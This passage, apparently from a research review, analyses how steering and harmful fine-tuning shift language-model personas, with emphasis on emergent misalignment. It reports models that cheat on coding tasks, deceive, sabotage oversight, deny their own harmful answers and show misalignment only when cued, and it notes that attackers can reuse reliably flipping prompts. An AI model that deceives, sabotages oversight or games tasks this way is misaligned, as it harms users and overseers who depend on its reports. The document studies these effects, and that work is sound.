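To see what pooling does, it helps to describe the width of each transition by a standard deviation. The curve σ(a(m − θ)) is the cumulative distribution of a random quantity centered on θ with a standard deviation of 1.81/a. If the thresholds themselves vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of s, and the slope is the same for all prompts, the two sources of variation are independent and their squares add:

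width of the pooled curve = √(s² + (1.81/a)²)

With a very steep slope of 22, each prompt goes from 10% to 90% within 0.2 units of steering, and the width for one prompt is 0.08. If the thresholds vary by 0.9, the pooled curve has a width of just over 0.9, almost all of it from differences between prompts. The running example, which has a much gentler slope of 2, also has a width of 0.9, so a researcher who plotted only averages could hardly tell the two cases apart.

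Suppose 1,000 prompts each flip completely at their own threshold strength. If 2 have flipped by m = 0, 18 by m = 1, 119 by m = 2 and 500 by m = 3, the averages exactly match the probabilities in the running example. Jalal-Kamali's experiment on clarifying questions, which used greedy decoding, was a real case of this.

The difference affects how reliably an attacker can misuse a model. At m = 1, if all prompts respond alike, any prompt produces the villain in about 18 of 1,000 attempts. If each prompt's response is a step, 18 in 1,000 prompts work every time and the rest never do, so an attacker who finds one of the 18 can keep using it.

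Bigelow and colleagues' results are averages of this sort. For each combination of steering strength and number of examples, they used 100 randomly chosen sequences of examples, each followed by a random question. They acknowledge that their formula fits the averages better than the raw data. They compare this with findings in cognitive science that groups of people can behave optimally when individuals don't, and that pooling one person's repeated answers can have the same effect.

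The formula still predicts average behavior, including the average number of examples at which a persona takes over. But the fitted slope may be well below the slope for a typical prompt. Thresholds probably vary, since statements differ in how strongly a model initially rejects them. An average of 50% could mean that the model gave the persona's answer a probability of about 50% on every question, or close to 100% on half of them and close to 0% on the rest.

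Pooling results across prompts also weakens the steady effect of weak steering as evidence against plateaus between personas. If different prompts reached the edge of a plateau at different steering strengths, each small increase in strength would push a few more prompts over the edge, and the average could still rise steadily. Bigelow and colleagues measured a probability for every prompt, so their raw data could probably show whether individual prompts changed abruptly or gradually.

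### Bimodal scores under a mean of 30

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) knew that the average in their steering experiment described few of the responses. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, they asked models to explain things like how to calculate a probability while steering them toward an unrelated topic. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question, even though the steering continued. In one case, it began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant answer. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

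Weak steering had little effect on the answers, and strong steering turned them into nonsense, so McKenzie and colleagues chose an intermediate strength for each topic, at which first attempts averaged a score of 30 over all prompts and repeated samples. The individual scores were bimodal, with most responses either largely on topic or completely derailed. Without steering, the models averaged about 90. If on-topic answers still scored 90 and derailed ones scored 0, an average of 30 would come from one on-topic answer for every two derailed ones, with no answer scoring near 30.

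The source of this mixture is unknown. Some prompts might derail the model every time and others never, or every prompt might derail it in two samples out of three. Because the calibration averaged over both prompts and samples, a mean of 30 fits either explanation. Part of the clustering could also come from the judge, if it tends to give extreme scores.

The same experiment shows how pooling can hide an effect that exists only in a narrow range. When McKenzie and colleagues calibrated the strength separately for each topic, Llama restarted its answer in 7.4% of responses. When they applied the same strength to all topics, the restart rate never rose above 2.7% at any of the ten strengths they tried. They explain that any one strength was too high for some topics, which produced gibberish, and too low for others. The 2.7% peak is only about six of some 226 responses, so its exact height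 is uncertain. But a rate of 7.4% would have meant about 17, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

Even a plot of one response can contain some averaging. McKenzie and colleagues smoothed their plot of activity inside Llama before and after a restart by averaging each new measurement with the previous plotted value. A sudden step from 0 to 1 would then appear as 0.5, 0.75, 0.88 and 0.94. The plot would therefore show a ramp a few tokens long whether the change was sudden or took several tokens.

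The study can't show how often models recover gradually, because its main judge counted a recovery only if the model explicitly started over. McKenzie and colleagues also tried a judge that rated any shift back toward the topic on a scale from 0 to 10. When a person rated 40 of the responses without seeing the judge's scores, they gave an average of only 3.3 to those the judge had rated 8 or higher. Some of these responses had never left the topic, and others were entirely in another language. The researchers therefore based no numerical claims on this judge.

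## What an intermediate projection means in a single response

Looking at one response at a time avoids averaging over runs, but an intermediate value can still mean several things. Suppose a response projects to 6, halfway between a model's usual Assistant responses at 10 and its villain responses at 2. The model may be writing as a blend of the two personas, one character with intermediate traits, such as a competent assistant with a cruel sense of humor. It may instead be alternating between them, with some tokens in the Assistant's voice and others in the villain's. Or the activation may encode a credence, meaning how probable each persona is given the text so far. A value of 6 would then mean that both are equally probable, and sampling would pick one.

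Measuring the projection at each token can reveal alternation if the values jump between 10 and 2. It can't distinguish a blend from a credence, because both can put a single token at 6, but the two make different words likely.

### How a blend and a credence differ

Suppose that at some point in a reply the Assistant would use a certain word with probability 0.9 and the villain with probability 0.001. If the next word is equally likely to come from either persona, the word's probability is the ordinary average:

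(0.9 + 0.001) / 2 ≈ 0.45

The logistic readout gives one possible formula for a blend. If the word's log-odds change linearly with the projection, a projection halfway between the personas gives log-odds halfway between the Assistant's 2.2 and the villain's −6.9. That is about −2.35, or a probability of 0.09.

An equal mixture makes a word likely if either persona would use it, while this kind of blend favors words that both might use. With more than two words to choose from, the blend averages the two personas' logits for each word. The invented example below shows the first word of a reply from the Assistant, from a pirate, from the mixture, and from the blend.

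| First word | Assistant | Pirate | Equal credence | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 19% |
| "Well" | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% | 62% |
| "Arr" | 0.1% | 90% | 45% | 19% |

The blend usually opens with "Well", which neither persona often does. But some words can't distinguish a blend from a credence. If one persona used a word with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, both calculations would give 0.5. The yes/no questions in Bigelow and colleagues' steering experiments come close to this symmetrical case if each persona strongly prefers its own answer, so the S-shaped curves would fit either reading equally well.

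The readings also differ in what should happen after the model writes a word that the Assistant uses 900 times as often as the villain. Under the credence reading, the word multiplies the odds of the Assistant by 900, so the projection should jump to almost 10, and the word's probability at the next similar point in the response should be 0.90. In a blend, the projection would stay near 6 and the probability near 0.09. If the personas alternated at random, the probability would average 0.45 at every such point.

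The closest test of a halfway activation used tasks instead of personas. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts that mixed examples of several tasks, such as adding two numbers and writing the sum in digits, English, French or Spanish. On one such prompt, Llama-3 70B gave each of the four correct answers a probability between 11% and 52%. The researchers extracted "task vectors", activations that encode which task to perform, from the smaller Llama-3 8B. When a prompt mixed two tasks, its task vector lay roughly on the line between the vectors for the separate tasks.

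They then inserted a weighted average of two task vectors into the model. The model again gave substantial probability to both tasks' answers, which fits a credence, but irrelevant answers became more likely than they were with mixed prompts. Averaging logits would have that effect, for the same reason it favors "Well" in the table, but any unnatural activation might too. The split also rarely lasted beyond the first token, after which the model tended to follow only one task.

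### Training as evidence about a character

The credence reading resembles a broader theory of what training does to a model. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that by learning to predict text in pre-training, a model learns to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems in that text. In their account, post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, then refines one of these characters.

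In its formal version, the persona selection model treats pre-training as producing a probability distribution over personas, including rival hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Each post-training example is evidence that raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the Assistant's response and lowers the weight of the others. The result is a distribution, so the prompt and chance still affect which version of the Assistant appears in a given run.

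This would explain why models trained to use archaic names for birds sometimes answered other questions as if they were living in the 19th century, such as by saying that the United States has 38 states. Suppose the odds that the Assistant is a 19th-century character start at one in a million, and each archaic name is 100 times as likely to come from such a character as from a modern one. Each example then adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the character's probability jumps from 1% after two examples to 50% after three and 99% after four.

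Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is only this kind of updating. In one experiment, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The model completed the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across many such messages, the version without post-training typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. If the post-trained model were only predicting text, the Assistant's preferences should not affect a coin flip in a user's message.

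The theory also doesn't assert that the Assistant is one consistent persona in all contexts, or that the model always stays in character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect, then that it was correct, and apologized. Marks and colleagues' best guess is that the model failed to reconcile two expectations about the Assistant: that it answers "No" to simple arithmetic questions, and that it knows arithmetic. The response looks more like alternation between characters than a blend of them or a single choice of one.

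Another open question is whether the Assistant's character fully explains the system's behavior. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the model is like an operating system that neutrally runs a simulated Assistant. At the other, it is like an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask. In between, a simple mechanism might route each request to a persona. For example, a model trained to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics could route questions about them to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. The user would be misled although neither character had lied, and a monitor for deceptive personas might find nothing.

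### Selecting a persona and carrying it out

Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R²A*, turned the idea of persona selection into a formula. They introduce a persona state z, which stands for the goals, principles and tendencies at work in a given task. With the task and any persona instructions together called the context, the formula is

P(response | context) = ∫ q(z | context) · P(response | context, z) dz

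The first factor, q, is selection, or how likely each persona state is in this context. The second is realization, or how likely the response is once the state is fixed. The integral adds up the contributions of all possible states. If only a few states are possible, the integral becomes a weighted sum.

The formula allows both a blend and a credence because z is continuous. If z is on the same scale as the projection, a blend puts all the weight of q at 6, while an even credence puts half at 10 and half at 2. Both average 6. Alternation fits the formula less well because z stays the same for the whole response.

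The formula doesn't help to measure q. Zhang and colleagues describe the formula as a functional decomposition that does not require the model to have separate selection and realization modules. They write that selection cannot be directly observed, so to train models to select better, they had to reward visible actions, such as asking for missing information or pointing out a false premise.

A related account suggests that the activations sometimes contain no hidden choice. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) treats a model without post-training as a mixture of possible speakers. Generating a reply is like drawing one speaker and letting that speaker write. Two runs from the same short description may invent incompatible details, because the description fits many people. Kang and colleagues argue that these details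 are not already in the prompt or the activations, so they have to be added to the prompt to keep later replies consistent.

They also argue that post-training moves a model from this mixture toward one consistent voice. In their dialogue tests, models without post-training predicted human replies about as well as their own, while chat versions predicted their own far better. A credence over many speakers may therefore describe a model better before post-training than after it.

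### Several personas in one chain of thought

Alternation is easiest to look for in a chain of thought, the reasoning that many recent models write before an answer. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) built difference-of-means directions for eight "reasoning personas", including a planner, an explorer and a verifier. They projected each token's activation onto all eight directions in each of four open-weight models. On average, the interpreter, which restates the problem, was strongest at the start, and the arbiter, which commits to an answer, was strongest at the end.

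The evidence that personas take distinct turns is weak, although this pattern looks like turn-taking. The projections changed more smoothly than another model's labels for the paragraphs. They predicted those labels better than a simple frequency ranking in only two of the four models. They also predicted whether the final answer was correct no better than projections onto random directions.

Herrmann and colleagues define a switching rate as the share of steps at which a different persona becomes the strongest. The measure counts any change in which score is highest, however small, so a steady blend of two personas could have a high switching rate if both scores stay close to 0.50 and fluctuate slightly. The eight persona directions also overlapped, with only about two to four independent directions among them. And one character can read, plan and check without becoming someone else. The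 researchers write that their measure doesn't imply that a model contains separate agents or voices.

### Angels and demons

A single projection also doesn't identify the alternative persona. Lu and colleagues found, for example, that the angel and the demon were at similar distances from the Assistant. If both project to 2, a value of 6 could mean an even chance of the Assistant or the demon, an even chance of the Assistant or the angel, or a blend of the Assistant with either. These possibilities carry very different risks. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 components to capture 70% of the variation among roles in persona space, so one axis inevitably merges many characters.

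To test how the projection relates to harmful answers, they combined 275 role prompts with 10 harmless questions to create 2,750 opening exchanges, and measured the projection of each reply. Then they followed every opening with each of 440 harmful requests. The projection's correlations with the rate of harmful answers were only 0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude, so a straight line through the data would account for 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

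A high projection predicts a harmless answer more reliably than a low projection predicts a harmful one. Replies near the Assistant's end were very rarely followed by harmful answers, while replies far from it were followed by them in some roles but not others. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the Assistant persona makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable.

### Drift in the odds, discreteness in the personas

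If projections encode credences, gradual drift and discrete personas can both be real. Suppose the probability that the villain writes the next reply is 2%, 10%, 30% and 50% before each of four replies. The projections just before those replies would be 9.8, 9.2, 7.6 and 6.0, by the same arithmetic as for a mixture of runs. Each reply would still come entirely from the Assistant or entirely from the villain. The probability of the villain would rise gradually, but behavior would flip only when a villainous reply was sampled. A projection of 9.2 would be a useful warning even if the conversation so far looked normal, because one in ten replies sampled from that point would be villainous.

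This account applies best just before a reply begins. Once a reply contains several distinctive words, the credence should be close to 0 or 1 and the projection near one of the ends. A projection that stays at 6 on every token of a long, distinctive reply is better evidence for a blend. Llama's gradual turn into a romantic companion may have been such a case, though only token-by-token projections could show this.

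There is good evidence that models can encode credences of some kind. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on symbols from a process with hidden states, each of which makes some symbols more likely. An ideal observer would use Bayes' rule to track the probability of each state. The researchers recovered these probabilities from the activations by linear regression, even when different sets of probabilities led to the same prediction for the next symbol. By analogy, a model could encode a rising probability of a villain while its next word stayed as typical of the Assistant as before.

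*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended this to six ordinary language models, prompting them with long sequences of letters from 40 such processes. Linear regression again recovered the ideal probabilities, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers replaced the encoded probabilities with unrelated ones, the models' predictions became much worse, so the models were using this information.

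### The case against reading projections as credences

These experiments had a known correct probability to compare with the activations, which persona directions lack. Researchers build these directions from finished responses, which fix the two ends of the scale but don't establish that the midpoint means a 50% probability. The projection might instead measure intensity, or how strongly a response expresses a trait. Probability and intensity are hard to separate in ordinary conversations, because a more villainous text is usually also stronger evidence for a villain.

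Steering gives a reason to suspect that a projection measures intensity rather than probability. A researcher can push a projection well past a persona's average, whereas a probability can't exceed 1. In Lu and colleagues' experiment with Qwen, stronger steering replaced the developer Alex Carter with the mystical C-17. If it had only raised the probability that the character was Alex Carter, Qwen should have played Alex Carter more consistently.

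The credence reading is testable only if researchers decide in advance how to convert projections into probabilities. A defender of the reading could reply that the projection tracks log-odds, which have no upper limit, or that strong steering moves probability to a third persona. Either is possible, but if researchers can choose the scale and add personas after seeing the results, they can make the reading fit almost anything.

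The path between two personas in activation space may be curved. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that models encoded their predictions about number sequences along curved surfaces in that space. If personas are encoded similarly, the midpoint of a straight line between two of them could lie off the surface and not correspond to any degree of belief the model normally forms.

Evidence from natural language is also weaker than evidence from letter sequences. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features arranged the way a set of probabilities would be. This arrangement can arise without any credence if each feature covers a different kind of context, so Levinson tested whether the features' combined position predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Only 5 of 13 candidate groups passed on at least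 one of two sample sets, and those 5 concerned things like grammatical person and sentence complexity rather than character.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) steered one model among eight hidden states as it wrote, to provide a known standard, then trained a small transformer on the text. The best R² for recovering the ideal probabilities was 0.49. A comparison model, trained on text in which the states followed one another in a different pattern, reached 0.41 on the same documents, so much of the result came from recognizing the current state. Jerpelea also warns that activations can retain traces of the previous state for a few tokens after a switch. A persona that had just changed completely could therefore briefly project to an intermediate value, even if the model was neither blending two personas nor giving them equal probability.

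## Evidence from models fine-tuned on harmful data

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its effects on the model's persona carry over to every later conversation, whereas steering and role-play prompts affect the persona only while they are in place. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

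In one example from *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) asked two fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open-weight model, to complete the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down and confronting them with a gun.

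Those answers could come from two different characters, so training might switch the model from one to the other. Researchers have looked for such a switch by training separate models on data with different shares of harmful examples, or by testing a single model repeatedly during training.

### Activations that move before behavior does

One researcher fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.1-8B, on medical advice of which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% was bad. The researcher then ran each fine-tuned model on the same prompts and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle) between its layer 12 activations and those of a model trained only on good advice. With 5% bad advice, this distance was already 28% of its value at 100% bad advice. With 10%, it was 45%.

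Behavior changed much later. On a broad set of open-ended questions, judge models flagged few answers until the dose reached 100%. The researcher then had Claude search for prompts that would expose the problem at lower doses. The most effective prompts offered fixed options, raised the stakes or gave the model an excuse to relax its standards. With these prompts, the judges began to flag a meaningful share of answers at 50%. The experiment was exploratory and covered one kind of bad data, so the percentages may not carry over to other models.

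In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar gap in GPT-4o, using a more specific internal measure. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many narrower features, each with its own direction. They searched its 2.1 million features for those that became more active after harmful fine-tuning and changed the model's behavior when used for steering. The most powerful one was active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering toward it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

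Wang and colleagues then trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. When 5% were bad, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

A threshold in the readout would produce this pattern without any internal switch. In the running example, the log-odds of the villain's answer are 2m − 6. Suppose a full dose has the same effect as setting m to 3, so the villain's answer appears half the time. If a 5% dose has 28% of that effect, the villain's answer appears 1.3% of the time, and a test with 20 answers would miss it about three times in four. If a 10% dose has 45% of the effect, the answer appears 3.6% of the time. Scoring can also hide small changes. In the search for better prompts, a prompt counted as exposing a model only if two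 judges both scored the model's answer at least 10 points below the benign model's. OpenAI's grader also used a cutoff.

A plateau would also fit these results. The experiments can't distinguish the two possibilities because they used judgments of the models' text at a few doses instead of measuring log-odds at many.

### Distance from a benign model

The larger problem is that cosine distance from a benign model measures how far activations have turned, but not in which direction. Suppose the benign model's activation is (10, 0, 0) and the fully poisoned model's is (10, 2, 0), so misalignment lies along the second coordinate. An activation of (10, 0, 1.05) has 28% of the poisoned model's cosine distance from the benign one, but it has not moved toward misalignment. Two models trained on good advice with different random seeds would also be some distance apart, and measuring that distance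 would show how much of the 28% to discount.

The percentages also need to be converted to angles to measure movement. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, so 28% of the distance corresponds to about 53% of the angle, and 45% to about 67%. If all of that movement were toward misalignment, the model in the logistic example would give the villain's answer about 6% and 12% of the time, and a test would be less likely to miss those rates. Either the readout is steeper than in the example or some of the movement is unrelated to misalignment.

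In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using both full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. LoRA made 3.4% of answers misaligned, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning. The shift in activations had a cosine similarity with a misalignment direction of 0.17 under the smallest version of LoRA and −0.10 under full fine-tuning. Measuring only how far the activations moved would have shown drift in both cases, but not its direction. The signs are uncertain, because a second, independent probe gave negative values for every fine-tuned version of the chat model, though full fine-tuning still had the lowest.

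Wang and colleagues' feature is better evidence of early movement toward misalignment, because steering had shown how it affects behavior. The feature also became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but in other tests it was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Persona vectors for traits such as evil are another directed measure. Anthropic fine-tuned models on data that induced bad traits, including a set of mistaken answers to math problems, and used the vectors to track the changes. How strongly a training set activated each persona vector, measured before fine-tuning, predicted well which traits the set would produce.

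However, adding a persona vector during training has nearly the opposite effect from adding it while the model answers. Anthropic found that steering toward evil during harmful fine-tuning kept the model from becoming evil, because the weights no longer had to move in that direction to fit the data. Drake and Eberstadt instead steered Qwen2.5-32B away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28%. In the 7B model, it rose from about 24% to 50%. A projection measured with steering on during training therefore poorly predicts how the finished model will behave.

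### Prompts that bring out a low dose

A test can also miss misalignment when its prompts don't resemble the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. With every mixture containing up to 90% insecure code, the rate of misaligned answers to standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck, stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and below 2.1% for GPT-4.1. The researchers then added a system prompt that told the model to write its answer inside a Python template, as in the insecure code data.

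| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, with template | GPT-4.1, with template |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 31% |
| 90% | 25% | 43% |

For GPT-4o, increasing the dose from 20% to 90% raised the log-odds of a misaligned answer by only about 0.15. Adding the template at the 20% dose raised them by at least 4.3. Most of the effect of the insecure code was therefore already present at 20%, but the standard questions did not reveal it. Similarly, in the Llama experiment, nearly half of the activation distance appeared by a dose of 10%.

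The template might add a fixed amount to the log-odds, as steering or examples in the prompt do. Dubiński and colleagues prefer to describe the models as having learned conditional personas, which appear when the prompt contains the right cue. Average rates can't distinguish between these explanations, but the results for individual questions are hard to fit with any single smooth curve. When GPT-4o was asked what it would wish for, misalignment peaked at an intermediate dose and then declined. On other questions, it appeared abruptly above some dose. To check that the ups and downs were not noise, the researchers trained six models at each of three doses, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. These differences between questions are not visible in the overall average, which rose steadily.

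### Abrupt change across training steps

Following one model through training avoids comparing separately trained models, but the spacing of the measurements then matters a lot. Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on insecure code for about 40 steps of 128 examples each and tested them every four or five steps. To isolate the effect of the insecure code, they subtracted the alignment score of a model trained on secure code. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference stayed near zero until step 8, by which point the model had already learned 93% of the insecure-code task. Alignment then fell sharply.

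The score was an average over 240 prompts, and averaging can't create a sudden drop, so answers to many prompts must have changed between the same two tests, which were at least 500 training examples apart. Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment in GPT-4o almost completely with about 120 examples of secure code. A change that fast would fit between two of Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, whether it was abrupt or gradual.

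The timing also varied between random seeds. In Qwen3-235B, the last test without significant misalignment came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with another, so a curve averaged over many seeds would look more gradual than either run. Most models did not change in this way, and only 2 of the 12 open-weight models became misaligned with both seeds. When the training data was reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average much earlier in learning the task.

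Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on flawed medical data and scored it every two steps for hallucination (making up facts) and evil. The hallucination score jumped as early as step 2. The evil score, on a scale from 0 to 100, began to rise at steps 14 to 16 and by step 20 had reached 31 with mildly misaligned data and 47 with strongly misaligned data. Park and colleagues call the rise in evil more gradual than the rise in hallucination, which is fair on a plot of the first 100 steps. On a plot of the whole run, which lasted more than 400 steps, the rise in evil would look like a jump at the beginning.

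They also report that hallucination precedes evil by 18 to 22 checkpoints. This gap can't be between the first signs of each trait, which appeared at most about seven checkpoints apart. Still, the order suggests that the model did not acquire a villainous character all at once. With flawed math data, the hallucination score rose above 60 while the evil score stayed below 1. Training on Anthropic's mistaken math answers did make a model evil, so the subject of the data alone doesn't determine which traits emerge.

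An abrupt change in the weights would be a more direct sign of a switch. In 2025, Turner and colleagues reported that a LoRA adapter rotated suddenly during training, at about the time the model became misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* tests this finding by comparing, at each step, the direction in which the adapter had just moved with the direction in which it moved next. The adapter turned suddenly at about step 200, but the turn did not coincide with the change in misaligned answers. In later phases of training, the turns came in waves, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

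The same experiment seemed to show hysteresis until the researchers controlled for answer length. After Qwen2.5-14B had recovered from training on risky financial advice, it stayed aligned when they trained it on risky advice again, as if it had settled into a state that was hard to leave. But the safe answers used for its recovery were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

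### All-or-nothing answers

Harmful fine-tuning also affects how a model plays other characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that it damages the internal representations that keep personas distinct. In the persona selection model, by contrast, training makes a darker character more likely but leaves the ability to play characters intact. Fine-tuning could both damage these representations and make a darker character more likely.

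GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B each played 100 characters, such as a tour guide specializing in Himalayan plants, and rated 30 items from a questionnaire about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model repeated every rating ten times. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code.

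The answers also became less repeatable. Costa and Vicente define repeatability as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of the repeated ratings. It fell by 75% on average after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after secure code, so most of the loss was not specific to insecure code. The size of the disagreements between repeated ratings differed more clearly. After secure code, about two-thirds of the disagreements spanned a single point. After insecure code, between 49% and 74% spanned two points or more, depending on the model. In GPT-4o, the highest and lowest ratings were at least four points apart for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question after insecure code, 2 after secure code, and none before fine-tuning.

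The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which multiplies the differences between logits by ten. A small change in the logits can therefore move the answer to the same question from 1 to 5, which looks like a change of character. In the invented example below, the six ratings have nearly equal logits, with slightly higher values at the ends.

| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
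| Probability at temperature 1 | 18% | 16% | 15% | 15% | 16% | 20% |
| Probability at temperature 0.1 | 21% | 6% | 3% | 3% | 6% | 60% |

At the lower temperature, 80% of the answers are endpoints, and repeated answers often jump from one endpoint to the other. A loss of certainty and a small bias toward the endpoints are enough to produce this pattern without discrete states.

A steeper readout is the other obvious explanation, but it fits less well by itself. If fine-tuning only made each answer respond more steeply to the character's attitude, most ratings would move to one end of the scale and stay there, so repeated answers should agree more often, but they agreed less often. A combination could still explain the results, such as a steeper readout of attitudes that had themselves become noisier. Each rating is a single token, so recording its probability at a temperature of 1 would help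 considerably in separating these explanations. Asking a character all 30 questions in one conversation would also help, because the answers should change together if a second character had taken over.

Costa and Vicente ruled out some simpler causes. No model's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by a statistically detectable amount, and GPT-4o looked up a number in a table 300 times without a mistake, with the same answer format and temperature. When the original models played eight toxic characters, they rated care and fairness low, whereas the models trained on insecure code still rated them high, so none of the eight characters could account for the new answers.

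Inside Qwen3-235B, the researchers gave the model 1,000 role prompts and measured how many directions the resulting activations varied along. Their measure is the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. Two equal variances give a ratio of 2. Variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation then lies along one direction. At the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after insecure code than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between the two fine-tuned models was only half a percentage point, and there was one training run of each kind.

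This is some evidence that characters become less distinct near the output. It is little evidence about whether they become discrete, because the ratio would be 1 whether characters were spread evenly along a line or bunched at its two ends.

### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

If harmful training switched the whole model to a malicious character, the model's description of itself should change along with its behavior. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. They scored its answers to 350 questions on topics such as discrimination and dangerous advice, and asked it whether it resembled a description of an aligned AI system or of a misaligned one.

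| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the first row coherent personas and the other three inverted personas. The inverted personas also tended not to identify their harmful answers as their own. When the researchers showed the insecure-code model one of its answers beside an invented alternative, it picked its own 97% of the time if the answer was harmless and 14% of the time if it was harmful. The model trained on risky financial advice recognized 99% of its harmful answers. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar but smaller difference between datasets.

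The split in self-description is probably less absolute than the table suggests. The researchers asked each question ten times and recorded the majority choice, so a model that picked one description 80% of the time would be recorded as choosing it on about 97% of questions. On a graded scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the inverted models rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. Self-description shifted in all six models, but in three of them it did not shift far enough to change the majority choice.

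Weckauff and colleagues also computed two difference-of-means directions in each model, one between harmful and harmless answers and one between misaligned and aligned self-descriptions. The two directions were nearly perpendicular. If a single variable controlled "malicious character", they should have overlapped somewhat, so harm and self-description can probably change separately. But the directions were nearly perpendicular in the coherent models too, so the angle can't explain why the two groups of models differ. The angle is also weaker evidence than steering would be, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular.

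A defender of the single switch could answer that a deceitful villain would claim to be aligned and deny its worst answers. Training on insecure code does teach a form of concealment, since the answers contain flaws without any mention of them. On this account, each dataset could still select one character, but harmful datasets would not all select the same one.

The repeated runs also count against a wholesale switch. For every model, more questions received a harmful answer in the worst of ten runs than in a single run. If training had replaced the Assistant completely, one run would have been about as harmful as the worst of ten. The insecure-code model's 65% would be expected if every answer had a 10% chance of being harmful, because 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. It would also fit a model that always gave harmful answers to some questions and rarely to others. These figures also don't rule out switching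 between runs, where the model answers every question in a run as the Assistant or every question as a villain. Testing for this requires comparing the variation between individual runs with the variation that independent answers would produce.

### How much harmful datasets have in common

Wang and colleagues found that different datasets activated different mixtures of persona features. Obviously bad advice activated features for sarcasm and satire, and the resulting models gave more absurd answers. Subtly bad advice activated a feature for understatement. Insecure code produced the most distinctive pattern, and answers from models trained on it were more likely to mention a desire for control.

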